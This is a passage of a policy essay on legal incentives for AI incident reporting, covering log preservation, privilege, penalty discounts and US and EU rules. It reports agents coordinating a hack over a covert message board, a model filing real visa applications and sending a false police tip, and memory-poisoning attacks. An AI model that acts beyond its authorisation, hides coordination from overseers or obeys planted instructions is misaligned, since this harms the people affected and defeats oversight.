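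The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems and obliges companies to keep them for at least six months, but it does not specify entries for tool use, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker works gradually. Someone who plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in January might trigger it in September, when the January logs could already be gone.

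AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an unsigned online guide, recommends that investigators treat an agent's statements about itself as evidence to analyse, not as testimony, and check whether the agent could write to its own log. Long-running agents often replace older parts of their working text with a summary to save space, so investigators should also ask what information this destroyed.

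Repairing the agent can destroy evidence too. Once Article 73 of the AI Act applies, it will require providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they have told the authorities, it will also forbid them to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The software company would have good reason to change its agent within the hour, since other clinics are using it. It could make the fix and still preserve the evidence if it first saved an untouched copy of the faulty version, with its settings and memory. The federal practices likewise call for preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, and for stronger controls before a system goes back into operation.

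A legal duty to preserve this material would have a clear advantage over a duty to write candid reports, because nobody would have to admit anything. Software can save logs automatically before anyone knows whether they will help or hurt the company. If a legislature later made reports inadmissible, victims could still use the logs to prove their case. But an office agent's logs contain medical records and customers' secrets, so storing them for years creates a target for thieves and conflicts with privacy laws that require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Keeping everything for a few months, and the relevant part for longer if someone reports an incident, would limit that risk.

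### Independent investigations

GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to analyse root causes, but even the EU does not currently require anyone from outside the company to do the analysis.

Outside investigators can add useful detail, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the breach with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating a hack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Engineers at other companies need that kind of detail to check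 whether their own agents have found a way to communicate. The US state laws would not have required OpenAI to provide it even if the breach had been reportable.

But OpenAI could have refused, and it could decide how much to show. GovAI complained that the investigations' narrow scope left important questions unanswered, as one would expect under those conditions. A company is also more likely to invite outsiders to examine an incident that the public already knows about. The Safety Board, by contrast, decides what to examine and can compel an airline to hand over records.

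### The short life of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried a safety board for software. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and private companies, to investigate major cyber incidents and publish the lessons. It completed three reviews. The last, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers stole US officials' email from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded that the theft had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

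An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not issue subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to put the board into law. CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* contains the department's draft, which Congress never passed. The draft borrows several ideas from aviation. It would have barred the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. Governments could not have used information obtained solely from a firm's voluntary submission to regulate or punish that firm. If a firm did not cooperate, the board could have issued a subpoena by a two-thirds vote of its federal members. Material obtained by subpoena would have had none of the protections for voluntary submissions, which would have given firms a reason to hand over documents voluntarily.

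The draft kept the board's private-sector members out of subpoena decisions. This addresses a potential conflict of interest, since people who understand a big cloud provider's systems usually work for it or for a competitor. An AI board would have even fewer qualified people to choose from.

An AI version would need to address two details of the draft. The draft protects only documents that a firm created solely to make its submission, so the engineer's memo, written to colleagues, would still be open to discovery. It also allows the government to use voluntary submissions to investigate or prosecute anyone suspected of committing the cyber incident they describe. In an ordinary hack, the reporting firm is the victim, but when a developer's own agent has done the hacking, the suspect may be the firm that filed the report. US hacking law generally requires intent, which makes a prosecution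 unlikely, but the clause would still concern a cautious lawyer.

Creating an AI board by statute would make it harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but would not guarantee its independence. By law, the National Transportation Safety Board's five members serve fixed terms, no more than three can come from one party, and the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nonetheless dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

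### The case for one body

Splitting the work among several agencies also has drawbacks. If an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, the agency that hears about it first should be able to order the developer to shut it down, or at least be able to reach, within minutes, someone who can. Several agencies would also compete for the few people who can work out what went wrong from an agent's logs. Aviation can support three agencies because it has thousands of aircraft and has trained investigators for decades, while frontier AI has a handful of developers. A regulator that never sees the reports may also keep enforcing rules that the reports show to be useless.

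Several proposals accept that reasoning. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would have AI providers notify a government agency, which would then help change their safety procedures. In Britain, ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* describes a think tank's plan for a single system that would coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate their causes and look for early signs of larger harms. The think tank wanted the government to learn about new kinds of harm through an established process rather than from the news. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States already works this way, receiving reports from nuclear power stations that it also inspects and fines.

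The nuclear example depends on inspectors who work at the power stations every day. An operator that expects an inspector to notice a fault loses little by reporting it. AI regulators have no inspectors inside developers, so they learn about internal failures mostly from what developers choose to tell them. A body that both collects reports and enforces the rules is therefore more likely to deter developers from reporting. If it had also tested a model before release, it would be investigating its own mistakes whenever the model failed.

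Some of these jobs need more separation than others. A single office could receive every urgent report, so that companies know where to send them, and pass mandatory reports of serious harm straight to the enforcement agency. The same office could receive voluntary reports of near misses under a rule like the FAA's, which would stop any agency from using them to impose a penalty. Investigation most needs to be independent, because investigators may have to criticise both the developer and the regulator. They would need subpoena powers, and developers would need to be under a duty to preserve evidence, but a small staff would be enough if they took only the worst few cases each year.

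## Protecting reports from use in court

The rule that stops the FAA from using NASA's reports binds only the FAA. A similar rule for AI would keep a regulator from fining the software company on the strength of its own report, but the patient's lawyer could still show that report to a jury. Protection in court needs separate rules, and people often confuse four of them:

- An exemption from public-records law lets an agency refuse to give the report to journalists and others who ask for it.
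- A no-admission rule provides that a firm does not accept blame by filing a report.
- Inadmissibility keeps the report from the jury.
- Privilege lets the firm refuse to give the report to the other side's lawyers.

Suppose the company reports the deletion to an agency, and the patient who received penicillin then sues. The table shows the effect each rule would have on its own.

| Protection | Can the patient's lawyer get the report from the agency through a public-records request? | Can the lawyer demand it from the company in discovery? | Can the jury see it? |
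|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | No | Yes | Usually |
| No-admission rule | Yes | Yes | Usually, but the company can deny that it admitted anything |
| Inadmissibility | Yes | Usually | No |
| Privilege | Depends on the statute | No | No |

A public-records exemption can prevent a lawsuit if the person harmed by a failure would have learned of it only from the report. Once that person has sued, the exemption does very little, because they can request the company's copy in discovery. The ban on hearsay does not help the company either, since US courts don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when its opponent offers it as evidence.

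### Medical devices and the no-admission rule

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Under section 803.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), such a report "is not necessarily an admission" that the device caused or contributed to the event, and the manufacturer may deny that it is one.

This helps a company that must report before it knows the cause. If the software company blames the agent on the third day and later finds a faulty disk, its lawyer can tell the jury that the first report was only a suspicion. But the patient's lawyer can still read the report to the jury. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting* warns that plaintiffs seek device reports to prove causation or notice, even though the reports are often incomplete, speculative or wrong. Several courts have admitted such reports as evidence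 in civil cases, according to MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*. The same regulations also make manufacturers keep a file on how they decided whether each event was reportable, and plaintiffs can ask for that too.

Hospitals that report device failures get a protection that manufacturers don't. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code (*Food and Drugs*), a hospital's report cannot be admitted into evidence or otherwise used in a private lawsuit unless the person who made it knew it was false. Congress protected those who notice a fault in someone else's product, so a copy of this law for AI would protect a report from a clinic that uses an AI system, but not one from the company that made the software.

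In *Contratto v. Ethicon, Inc* (Zimmerman, 2004), a judge ruled that the ban on using hospitals' reports applied only in lawsuits against the hospital or doctor who had made the report. Rene Contratto had a hernia operation in which doctors used Intergel, a substance meant to reduce internal scarring. According to her lawsuit, it solidified inside her and seriously injured her. She asked the manufacturers for earlier complaints about Intergel and for their investigations of those complaints. They replied that the ban also covered any file based on a hospital's report, but the judge ordered them to produce the files with the names removed.

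The judge also pointed out that Congress mentions discovery explicitly when it wants to prevent it, as it did for certain road-safety data and for reviews of military medical care. An AI law that made reports inadmissible without mentioning discovery would probably let the patient's lawyer read the company's report, learn about the March test, and call the testers as witnesses. The jury would then hear most of the report's contents through their testimony.

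### Why the facts stay available

Privilege would prevent the opposing lawyer from reading the report, but not from finding out what happened. The Supreme Court made this distinction for attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A company can withhold what an employee told its lawyer, but the employee cannot refuse to answer a question about the facts just because they also discussed them with that lawyer. The engineer would therefore have to say under oath whether testers saw the fault in March. The opposing lawyer could also demand the agent's logs, its permissions and the test results, because the company created them in the ordinary course of business.

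Without this limit, a company could hide any damaging document by attaching it to an incident report. Reporting would then leave the patient worse off, and the firms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to file.

The engineer's memo is not protected because it was written as a note to colleagues. If the company later sent a copy to an agency, a statute might protect the agency's copy, but the original would normally remain open to discovery. To protect such an analysis, the company would have to prepare it for the protected reporting system from the start.

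A privilege puts the patient at a disadvantage even when every log survives, because the facts can still be hard to find. A lawyer who has never heard of the March test may not think to ask about it, and may need to hire an expensive expert to read millions of log entries.

### The Patient Safety Act

US health care has the most experience with a privilege for error reports. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a voluntary system in which hospitals and other providers report errors to patient safety organisations. These organisations, which cannot be health insurers, collect reports from several providers, look for patterns and send back advice.

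The Act protects "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a provider's report, memo or analysis qualifies if it could improve the safety or quality of care, and if the provider prepared it to report to a patient safety organisation and then did so. The organisation's own analyses and the provider's deliberations within its reporting system also qualify.

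The Act shields work product from subpoenas, discovery and public-records requests, and bars courts from admitting it as evidence. The material stays privileged when a provider shares it in a way the Act allows. A narrow exception applies in criminal cases if a judge, after reviewing the material in private, finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Employers may not punish staff who report in good faith.

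The Act does not cover medical records, billing information or other original records. It also does not cover anything a provider collects or keeps separately from the reporting system, even if the provider sends a copy to a patient safety organisation.

The purpose of a document can therefore matter more than its contents. The Department of Health and Human Services gave examples in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (HHS, 2016), its guidance on the law. A witness's written account is not protected if the hospital wanted it for handling legal claims, but it could be if the hospital prepared it solely for a patient safety organisation. The witness can testify in either case. A maintenance log is not protected, but a later analysis of whether the machine malfunctioned could be. Records that a regulator requires are never protected. HHS said Congress wanted to protect the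 additional information that a voluntary system would produce, without taking away records that patients could already obtain.

Some evidence suggests that providers value this protection. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery, although this measures only their stated intentions. HHS's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the privilege.

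### How courts have narrowed the privilege

The hardest cases involve records that state law already requires. In 2004 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". Southern Baptist Hospital kept its "occurrence reports" in the system it used for reporting to a patient safety organisation. When Jean Charles sued for malpractice and asked for records of adverse incidents, the hospital handed over some reports and withheld others as work product.

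The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital in January 2017. According to Midpage's case summary, *Jean Charles, Jr., etc. v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc., etc* (2017), the court held that records a hospital creates or maintains because state law requires them are not work product, wherever the hospital stores them. In its petition to the US Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked whether a state could override Congress's definition of work product. A state with that power could shrink the federal privilege simply by requiring more records. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

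In December 2025, Kentucky's Supreme Court considered the case of Marietta Jones, a patient with liver disease who had fallen on the way to the bathroom at a hospital in Paducah and fractured her hip. Her illness had left her confused, and she had no memory of the fall. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page root cause analysis.

Justice Bisig's opinion in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025) held that the incident report was not privileged, even though the hospital said it had also sent the report to a patient safety organisation. The report was not privileged because state rules required hospitals to track incidents, and the hospital's policy for complying with those rules required staff to write a report before the end of the shift. The root cause analysis was privileged in full. The trial judge had ordered the hospital to hand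 over the facts in it because Jones's medical record did not say where or how she fell. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Act has no exception for facts inside a protected document, however much a patient needs them. Jones could look for the same facts in other documents, or through written questions and sworn interviews.

Separating the factual report from the analysis of causes seems reasonable. A patient who remembers nothing gets the account written on the day, and the hospital can discuss causes without creating evidence for her case. But this works only because the state required a factual report. A Kentucky Bar Association summary calls the exception for mandatory records "questionable", and the American Medical Association has objected to a similar ruling in Illinois. Henry's *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report* describes that ruling, in which a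 court ordered a hospital to disclose the report that had triggered its safety review. In the Pennsylvania case of *Ungurian v. Beyzman*, reported by MedCity News, a hospital failed to protect even its root cause analysis from disclosure.

In 2024 a federal appeals court widened the privilege further. Tara Loux, a doctor, sued the Florida hospital group BayCare for employment discrimination and asked for its quality files and referral logs. The trial judge required BayCare to show that it had prepared them solely for a patient safety organisation. The appeals court rejected that test in *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc* because the Act does not contain it. According to Katten's *11th circuit rejects sole purpose argument as basis for denying privilege protections*, the court also found that part of HHS's 2016 guidance contradicted the department's own regulation, which lets a provider use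 work product internally for any purpose. The trial judge then re-examined the files and upheld the privilege, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

An AI company would need to be able to use the analysis internally without losing the privilege. If the privilege ended when engineers used the analysis to repair the agent, the company could protect the report only by not using it for the repair. The company would also need to know before writing the analysis whether the privilege would hold. Hospitals still cannot always tell whether it will, two decades after the Act was passed.

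### Apologies and offers of compensation

Legal protection for what a firm says can backfire if people learn from the firm's statement that they have a claim. By 2019, 39 US states and the District of Columbia had made doctors' apologies inadmissible in malpractice trials, according to *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019). The laws were meant to get doctors to apologise more and patients to sue less.

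The study compared malpractice claims with and without apology laws, using insurance data that Vanderbilt University describes as proprietary. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or on the average payment. For other doctors, they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. McMichael and colleagues think this is because surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already, whereas someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may first learn of the mistake from the apology. The patient's lawyer cannot quote the apology in court, but can use the medical records to prove the mistake.

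By contrast, Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were 13%, or $32,342, lower in states with apology laws. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of payments made since 1991. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review that describes the study, notes that the database includes only cases in which someone paid. The data therefore cannot show whether the laws led to claims that ended without payment. A rise in small claims could also lower the average payment while raising the total. The insurance data are better evidence of whether protected apologies lead to more claims.

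Some hospitals go beyond apologising and run communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they tell patients about harm, investigate, explain what they found, and offer compensation where their care fell short. The University of Michigan Health System began one in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared its claims before and after the programme was fully in place, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The time to resolve a typical claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and average monthly liability costs fell by 59%.

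The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in later years, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement. Later results from Massachusetts were more modest. Mello and colleagues (2017) followed cases at four hospitals there and found that 91% did not meet the programme's criteria for compensation. The median payment in the others was $75,000, and only 5% of all cases led to a claim or lawsuit. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared the same hospitals with others that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a 2024 review, includes five studies in a category that covers both these programmes and apology laws. Three reported fewer claims and lower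 costs, and one found no clear effect.

Fewer lawsuits could also mean that patients accepted too little because they had no lawyer. But the results show that a hospital can admit mistakes without causing many more claims if it also compensates patients. An apology law gives patients a reason to claim but no money, which may explain why its results look worse.

The programmes may also produce better investigations. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that inquiries run by a hospital's patient safety leader are more likely to reveal risks than inquiries shaped by litigation. Boothman helped create Michigan's programme, so he is partly defending his own work.

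A software company would find such a programme harder to copy. Michigan's health system employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organisation could investigate, admit fault and pay. After the deletion, the clinics, the software company, the model's developer and several insurers might dispute who owed the patient money. The software company's insurer might refuse to pay if the company admitted fault without its permission.

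Liability is not the only obstacle to candour. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, observe that after 25 years of effort, hospitals still struggle to tell patients the truth reliably, partly because people minimise mistakes and hope the problem will go away.

### Putting lawyers in charge

AI companies have no equivalent of the Patient Safety Act, but they can get some protection by having lawyers run their incident investigations. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This protection is weaker than privilege because a court can order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship.

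McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents to shared records, but eight years later few do. He now advises them to collect incidents internally and have their in-house lawyers translate each one into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He thinks this is difficult but possible, and is working on how to do it with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

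In the invented incident, the engineer would describe the deletion to a company lawyer rather than to colleagues. The lawyer would write a privileged analysis and send the engineers a one-line instruction that a human must confirm every bulk deletion. The company would fix the agent without creating the memo.

This is better than not investigating, but the engineers get the fix without an explanation of the failure. Someone building a tool that merges patient records would not learn that the agent mistakes incomplete records for duplicates, and could repeat the error in a product that never deletes anything in bulk. Other companies would learn nothing. McGregor's advice may improve safety inside each company but does not produce the shared records he originally wanted.

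McGregor also notes that many companies already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents or harms. These records are useful to engineers, but giving them a different name does not protect them legally, because a request for every document about the deletion would cover a bug report as well as a memo.

A company also cannot make everything privileged by involving a lawyer. If a document's main purpose is to improve the product, a court may treat it as ordinary business advice. After hackers stole Capital One customers' data in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers suing it,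 because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Target had more success in 2015, having run two investigations of its own data breach, one for the business and one for its lawyers. The court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material, partly because the customers' lawyers could get the facts from the other investigation.

Florida's courts have gone further in opening health care incident reports to patients. Daily Business Review's *Amendment 7 Broadens Again* (2018) describes *Edwards v. Thomas*, a 2017 decision about a surgeon who clipped a patient's bile duct. The state's Supreme Court gave patients access to outside reviewers' reports on such incidents and to factual material that hospitals' lawyers had prepared. According to Midpage, it left open whether patients could also see the lawyers' opinions or their communications with clients.

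Companies can respond to decisions like the one against Capital One by writing less. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, using court decisions, contracts and interviews with more than 60 people who respond to data breaches. Lawyers often ran the response and, to protect privilege, told technical investigators not to recommend improvements or not to write a report at all. They also restricted which of the company's employees could see the findings. As a result, the people responsible for preventing the next breach could learn less from the investigation. Wei and Heim cite this research to warn that firms may keep fewer records, which would make incident reporting less useful.

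Interviews cannot show how often this happens or how many later breaches it causes. But the mechanism would apply at least as strongly to AI agents, whose failures depend on long sequences of steps that nobody can remember accurately without notes. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it. The Patient Safety Act already does roughly this for hospitals, letting safety staff write and share a candid analysis without first turning it into legal advice.

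### Europe makes silence expensive in court

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive pushes companies in the opposite direction. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but a victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

Courts in most EU countries have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a defendant's documents than American courts have. Under the directive, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form people can understand, so the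 company could not simply hand over millions of lines of logs.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if

- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume causation too. When technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

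Suppose the software company sells a version of its agent to clinics in Germany in 2027, and the agent deletes another patient's allergy record. The patient can claim for any resulting physical injury. The clinics cannot recover the cost of their lost records under the directive, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the company refuses to disclose its logs after a court order, the court will presume that the agent was defective. The company will then need evidence to rebut this, which gives it a reason to investigate the failure properly beforehand.

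The sentence about the March test would hurt the defendant less in this case than in an American one, because the patient doesn't have to prove negligence and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The sentence about confusing incomplete records with duplicates would still be close to proof of a defect, and the directive has no special exemption for incident reports.

A company might still hope to gain by keeping no logs, since a court can only order it to disclose evidence that it has. The directive's preamble partly removes this incentive by treating a failure to keep legally required logs as a breach of safety rules, which leads to a presumption that the product is defective. But the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems are postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, and an office agent that tidies databases may never count as high-risk.

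### What the AI reporting laws leave open

California, New York and Illinois exempt critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, but those exemptions do not determine whether plaintiffs can obtain the reports and use them in court. Wei and Heim list the discoverability of reports among the questions that policymakers still need to answer. Under the ordinary rules, a plaintiff could demand the developer's copy, and a judge would usually allow the jury to see the relevant parts. The Kentucky decision is consistent with this, since it denied privilege to a report that the hospital was required to make.

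A developer that reports an incident may also lose protection it already has. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to a government agency loses the privilege against everyone else. A developer that attached its lawyers' analysis to a report might then have to give that analysis to plaintiffs. Developers' lawyers will therefore advise them to send only the "short and plain statement" that the states require.

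Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also give the EU a root-cause analysis. EU authorities must keep the analysis confidential, but that duty does not bind American courts. A developer that prepared the analysis for the EU will struggle to convince a California judge that it was legal advice. A plaintiff in a US lawsuit might then get a fuller account of the failure from the European report than from the one filed in California.

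A state such as California could pass its own privilege, but it would not work everywhere. Federal courts generally apply state privilege law to state claims and federal privilege law to federal claims, and a court in another state might not follow California's rule. The Patient Safety Act avoids most of this problem by overriding contrary federal, state and local law, and Congress could do the same for AI. Representative Moran's bill would bar the use of reports in court against the developer, but if the final text doesn't mention discovery, courts may read it as narrowly as the judge in *Contratto* read the device law. The jury would then not see the report, but the patient's lawyer could still use it to find evidence.

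Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymised database. The health-care cases suggest a way to treat the two differently in court. Plaintiffs could obtain the mandatory report, which would state what happened, which version of the system was involved and what the company already knew about the fault. The voluntary analysis of causes would be privileged, even when engineers used it to repair the product.

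The privilege should apply only if the company keeps the logs and test results. If the company let them expire, a court could let the patient see the analysis. This would give the company a reason to preserve the evidence, and the patient would not lose the only surviving account of what testers saw in March.

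## Reducing penalties and punitive damages for firms that report

A privilege can keep the software company's analysis of the deletion from the jury, but the company is still liable for whatever the patient can prove with other evidence, and a regulator can still fine it. Lawmakers can instead leave the report open to everyone and reduce the company's penalties and punitive damages because it reported.

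Governments could reduce the fine, the punitive damages or the compensation that a firm owes if it reports a failure. Reducing compensation would leave victims to bear part of their losses, but they could still recover those losses in full if only the fine or punitive damages were reduced.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced fines under its Audit Policy to companies that discover, report and correct their own violations of environmental rules. It revised the policy in 2000.

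The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One takes back the money a company saved by breaking a rule, for example by not buying a filter. The other, the "gravity-based" part, reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions, and cuts it by 75% for a company that meets all of them except systematic discovery. It can still collect the savings in either case.

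Suppose a factory saved $20,000 by not buying a filter and would normally owe another $100,000 for the gravity of the violation. If its own audit found the problem and it meets the other conditions, it pays $20,000. If an employee noticed the problem by chance instead, the factory pays $45,000. If it doesn't report the problem and an inspector finds it, it pays $120,000. The EPA also normally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, but it makes no such commitment about individual managers.

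| Condition | What the EPA requires | The deletion of the clinics' records |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An audit or compliance system found the violation | Met if a routine review of the agent's logs found it |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or order required the monitoring that found it | Not met if the law required the company to review those logs |
| Prompt disclosure | Written notice within 21 days | The clock starts when any employee has good reason to suspect a violation |
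| Independence | The company reports before the EPA or an outsider would probably have found the violation | Not met if the clinics have already complained |
| Correction | A repair, normally within 60 days, and a remedy for any harm | The confirmation step must reach every customer |
| Prevention | Steps to stop it happening again | Tests of each new version for the same fault |
| No repetition | No closely related violation at the same site in three years, and no pattern across the company's sites in five | Hard to apply, because one agent runs at thousands of customers' sites |
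| Limited harm | No serious actual harm, no imminent and substantial danger, no breach of an earlier order or settlement | Not met, because a patient was injured |
| Cooperation | The company gives the EPA the information it needs | The company hands over the logs and test results |

A useful rule for AI would waive the whole penalty when a company reports a failure it found by reviewing its agents' logs, and three quarters of the penalty when it learned of the failure by luck. This would reward companies for looking, which partly offsets their incentive not to look. A discount for reporting alone would leave that incentive in place.

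But a law on AI incidents could not copy the whole list. If the law required developers to keep and review logs, almost nothing they found there would count as a voluntary discovery. The harm condition is a bigger obstacle. California's duty to report usually starts only after someone has died or been injured, and the EPA would refuse relief in those cases. A California developer could therefore get a penalty reduction only for incidents it was not required to report.

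The EPA excludes violations that cause serious harm from its penalty reductions for self-reporting, because the public would object to forgiving a company that had poisoned a river. An AI law could meet that objection by reducing penalties and punitive damages without reducing victims' compensation.

### What self-reporting companies did next

The main worry about such a policy is that companies will report violations to get lower penalties, then carry on as before. Toffel and Short (2011) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* by comparing facilities that had reported their own violations under the Audit Policy with similar ones that had not, before and after the reports. The facilities that had reported then complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which Toffel and Short thought their later behaviour justified.

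This is good evidence that regulators can learn something about a company from a self-report, but weaker evidence that reporting, or the discount, made companies behave better. Managers who had already decided to take compliance seriously might have both reported old violations and prevented new ones. Matching similar facilities reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because no database records a manager's intentions.

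*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. So the discount attracts companies that already think they might get caught. Since no agency routinely inspects AI developers, the same discount would probably bring in fewer reports from them.

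The violations that companies report may also be the less important ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found itself, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, often missing paperwork. A company risks little by reporting a late form, since nobody will sue over it. But the Audit Policy doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits, so its penalty discount gives them the least incentive to report violations for which victims could claim the most. An agency that judged a similar policy for AI by the number of reports could easily think it was working while serious failures went unreported.

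### Washington moves from threats to relief

The US government changed its approach to AI incidents within about two months in late 2026. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed real visa applications, the White House's AI task force told developers to report such behaviour and remedy it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

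Another unintended action that Anthropic disclosed shows why reporting deadlines are hard to set. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic might well have met a deadline like the EPA's, which is 21 days from discovery, because most of the delay came before the company noticed the tip. Starting the deadline at discovery gives companies that rarely check their logs more time to report, though the EPA's larger discount for systematic discovery would at least give them a reason to check more often.

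The task force met again on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Reuters story, published in The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), adds that the aim was to let them report without fear of legal consequences.

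*白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language financial news site 金融界, cites an unnamed official as saying that agencies should limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report major security incidents. Task force officials reportedly told the agencies that their old enforcement standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing critical information. The head of the Federal Trade Commission attended the meeting, weeks after the commission had signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products.

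In a memo on 7 December, the White House told agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they have no duty to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, quotes an instruction to immediately review policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting".

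The word "cybersecurity" may exclude the original incident. The State Department said the visa applications never compromised its systems, so the incident looks more like a control incident than a cybersecurity incident. A bank attacked by an AI agent clearly has something to report under the memo. But the memo may not cover the company whose agent strayed onto a government website, or the software company whose agent deleted records it had permission to delete.

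The memo also does not affect private lawsuits. Agencies can choose not to impose their own fines, but a president cannot cancel a patient's state-law claim by writing to federal agencies. State attorneys general can still enforce the frontier-AI laws. So far, the memo only instructs agencies to find ways of giving relief. Until an agency publishes its terms, a developer's lawyer cannot say what relief a report filed this month would bring, or whether the offer will still hold when the 12 months are over.

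A statute could offer firms more protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, provided they share it in the way the law prescribes. But a customer can still sue over the careless security that let an attacker in. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities want Congress to extend them to 2035. *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the law. The memo would be a poor substitute because it cannot stop anyone from suing.

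### Investigations in Brussels

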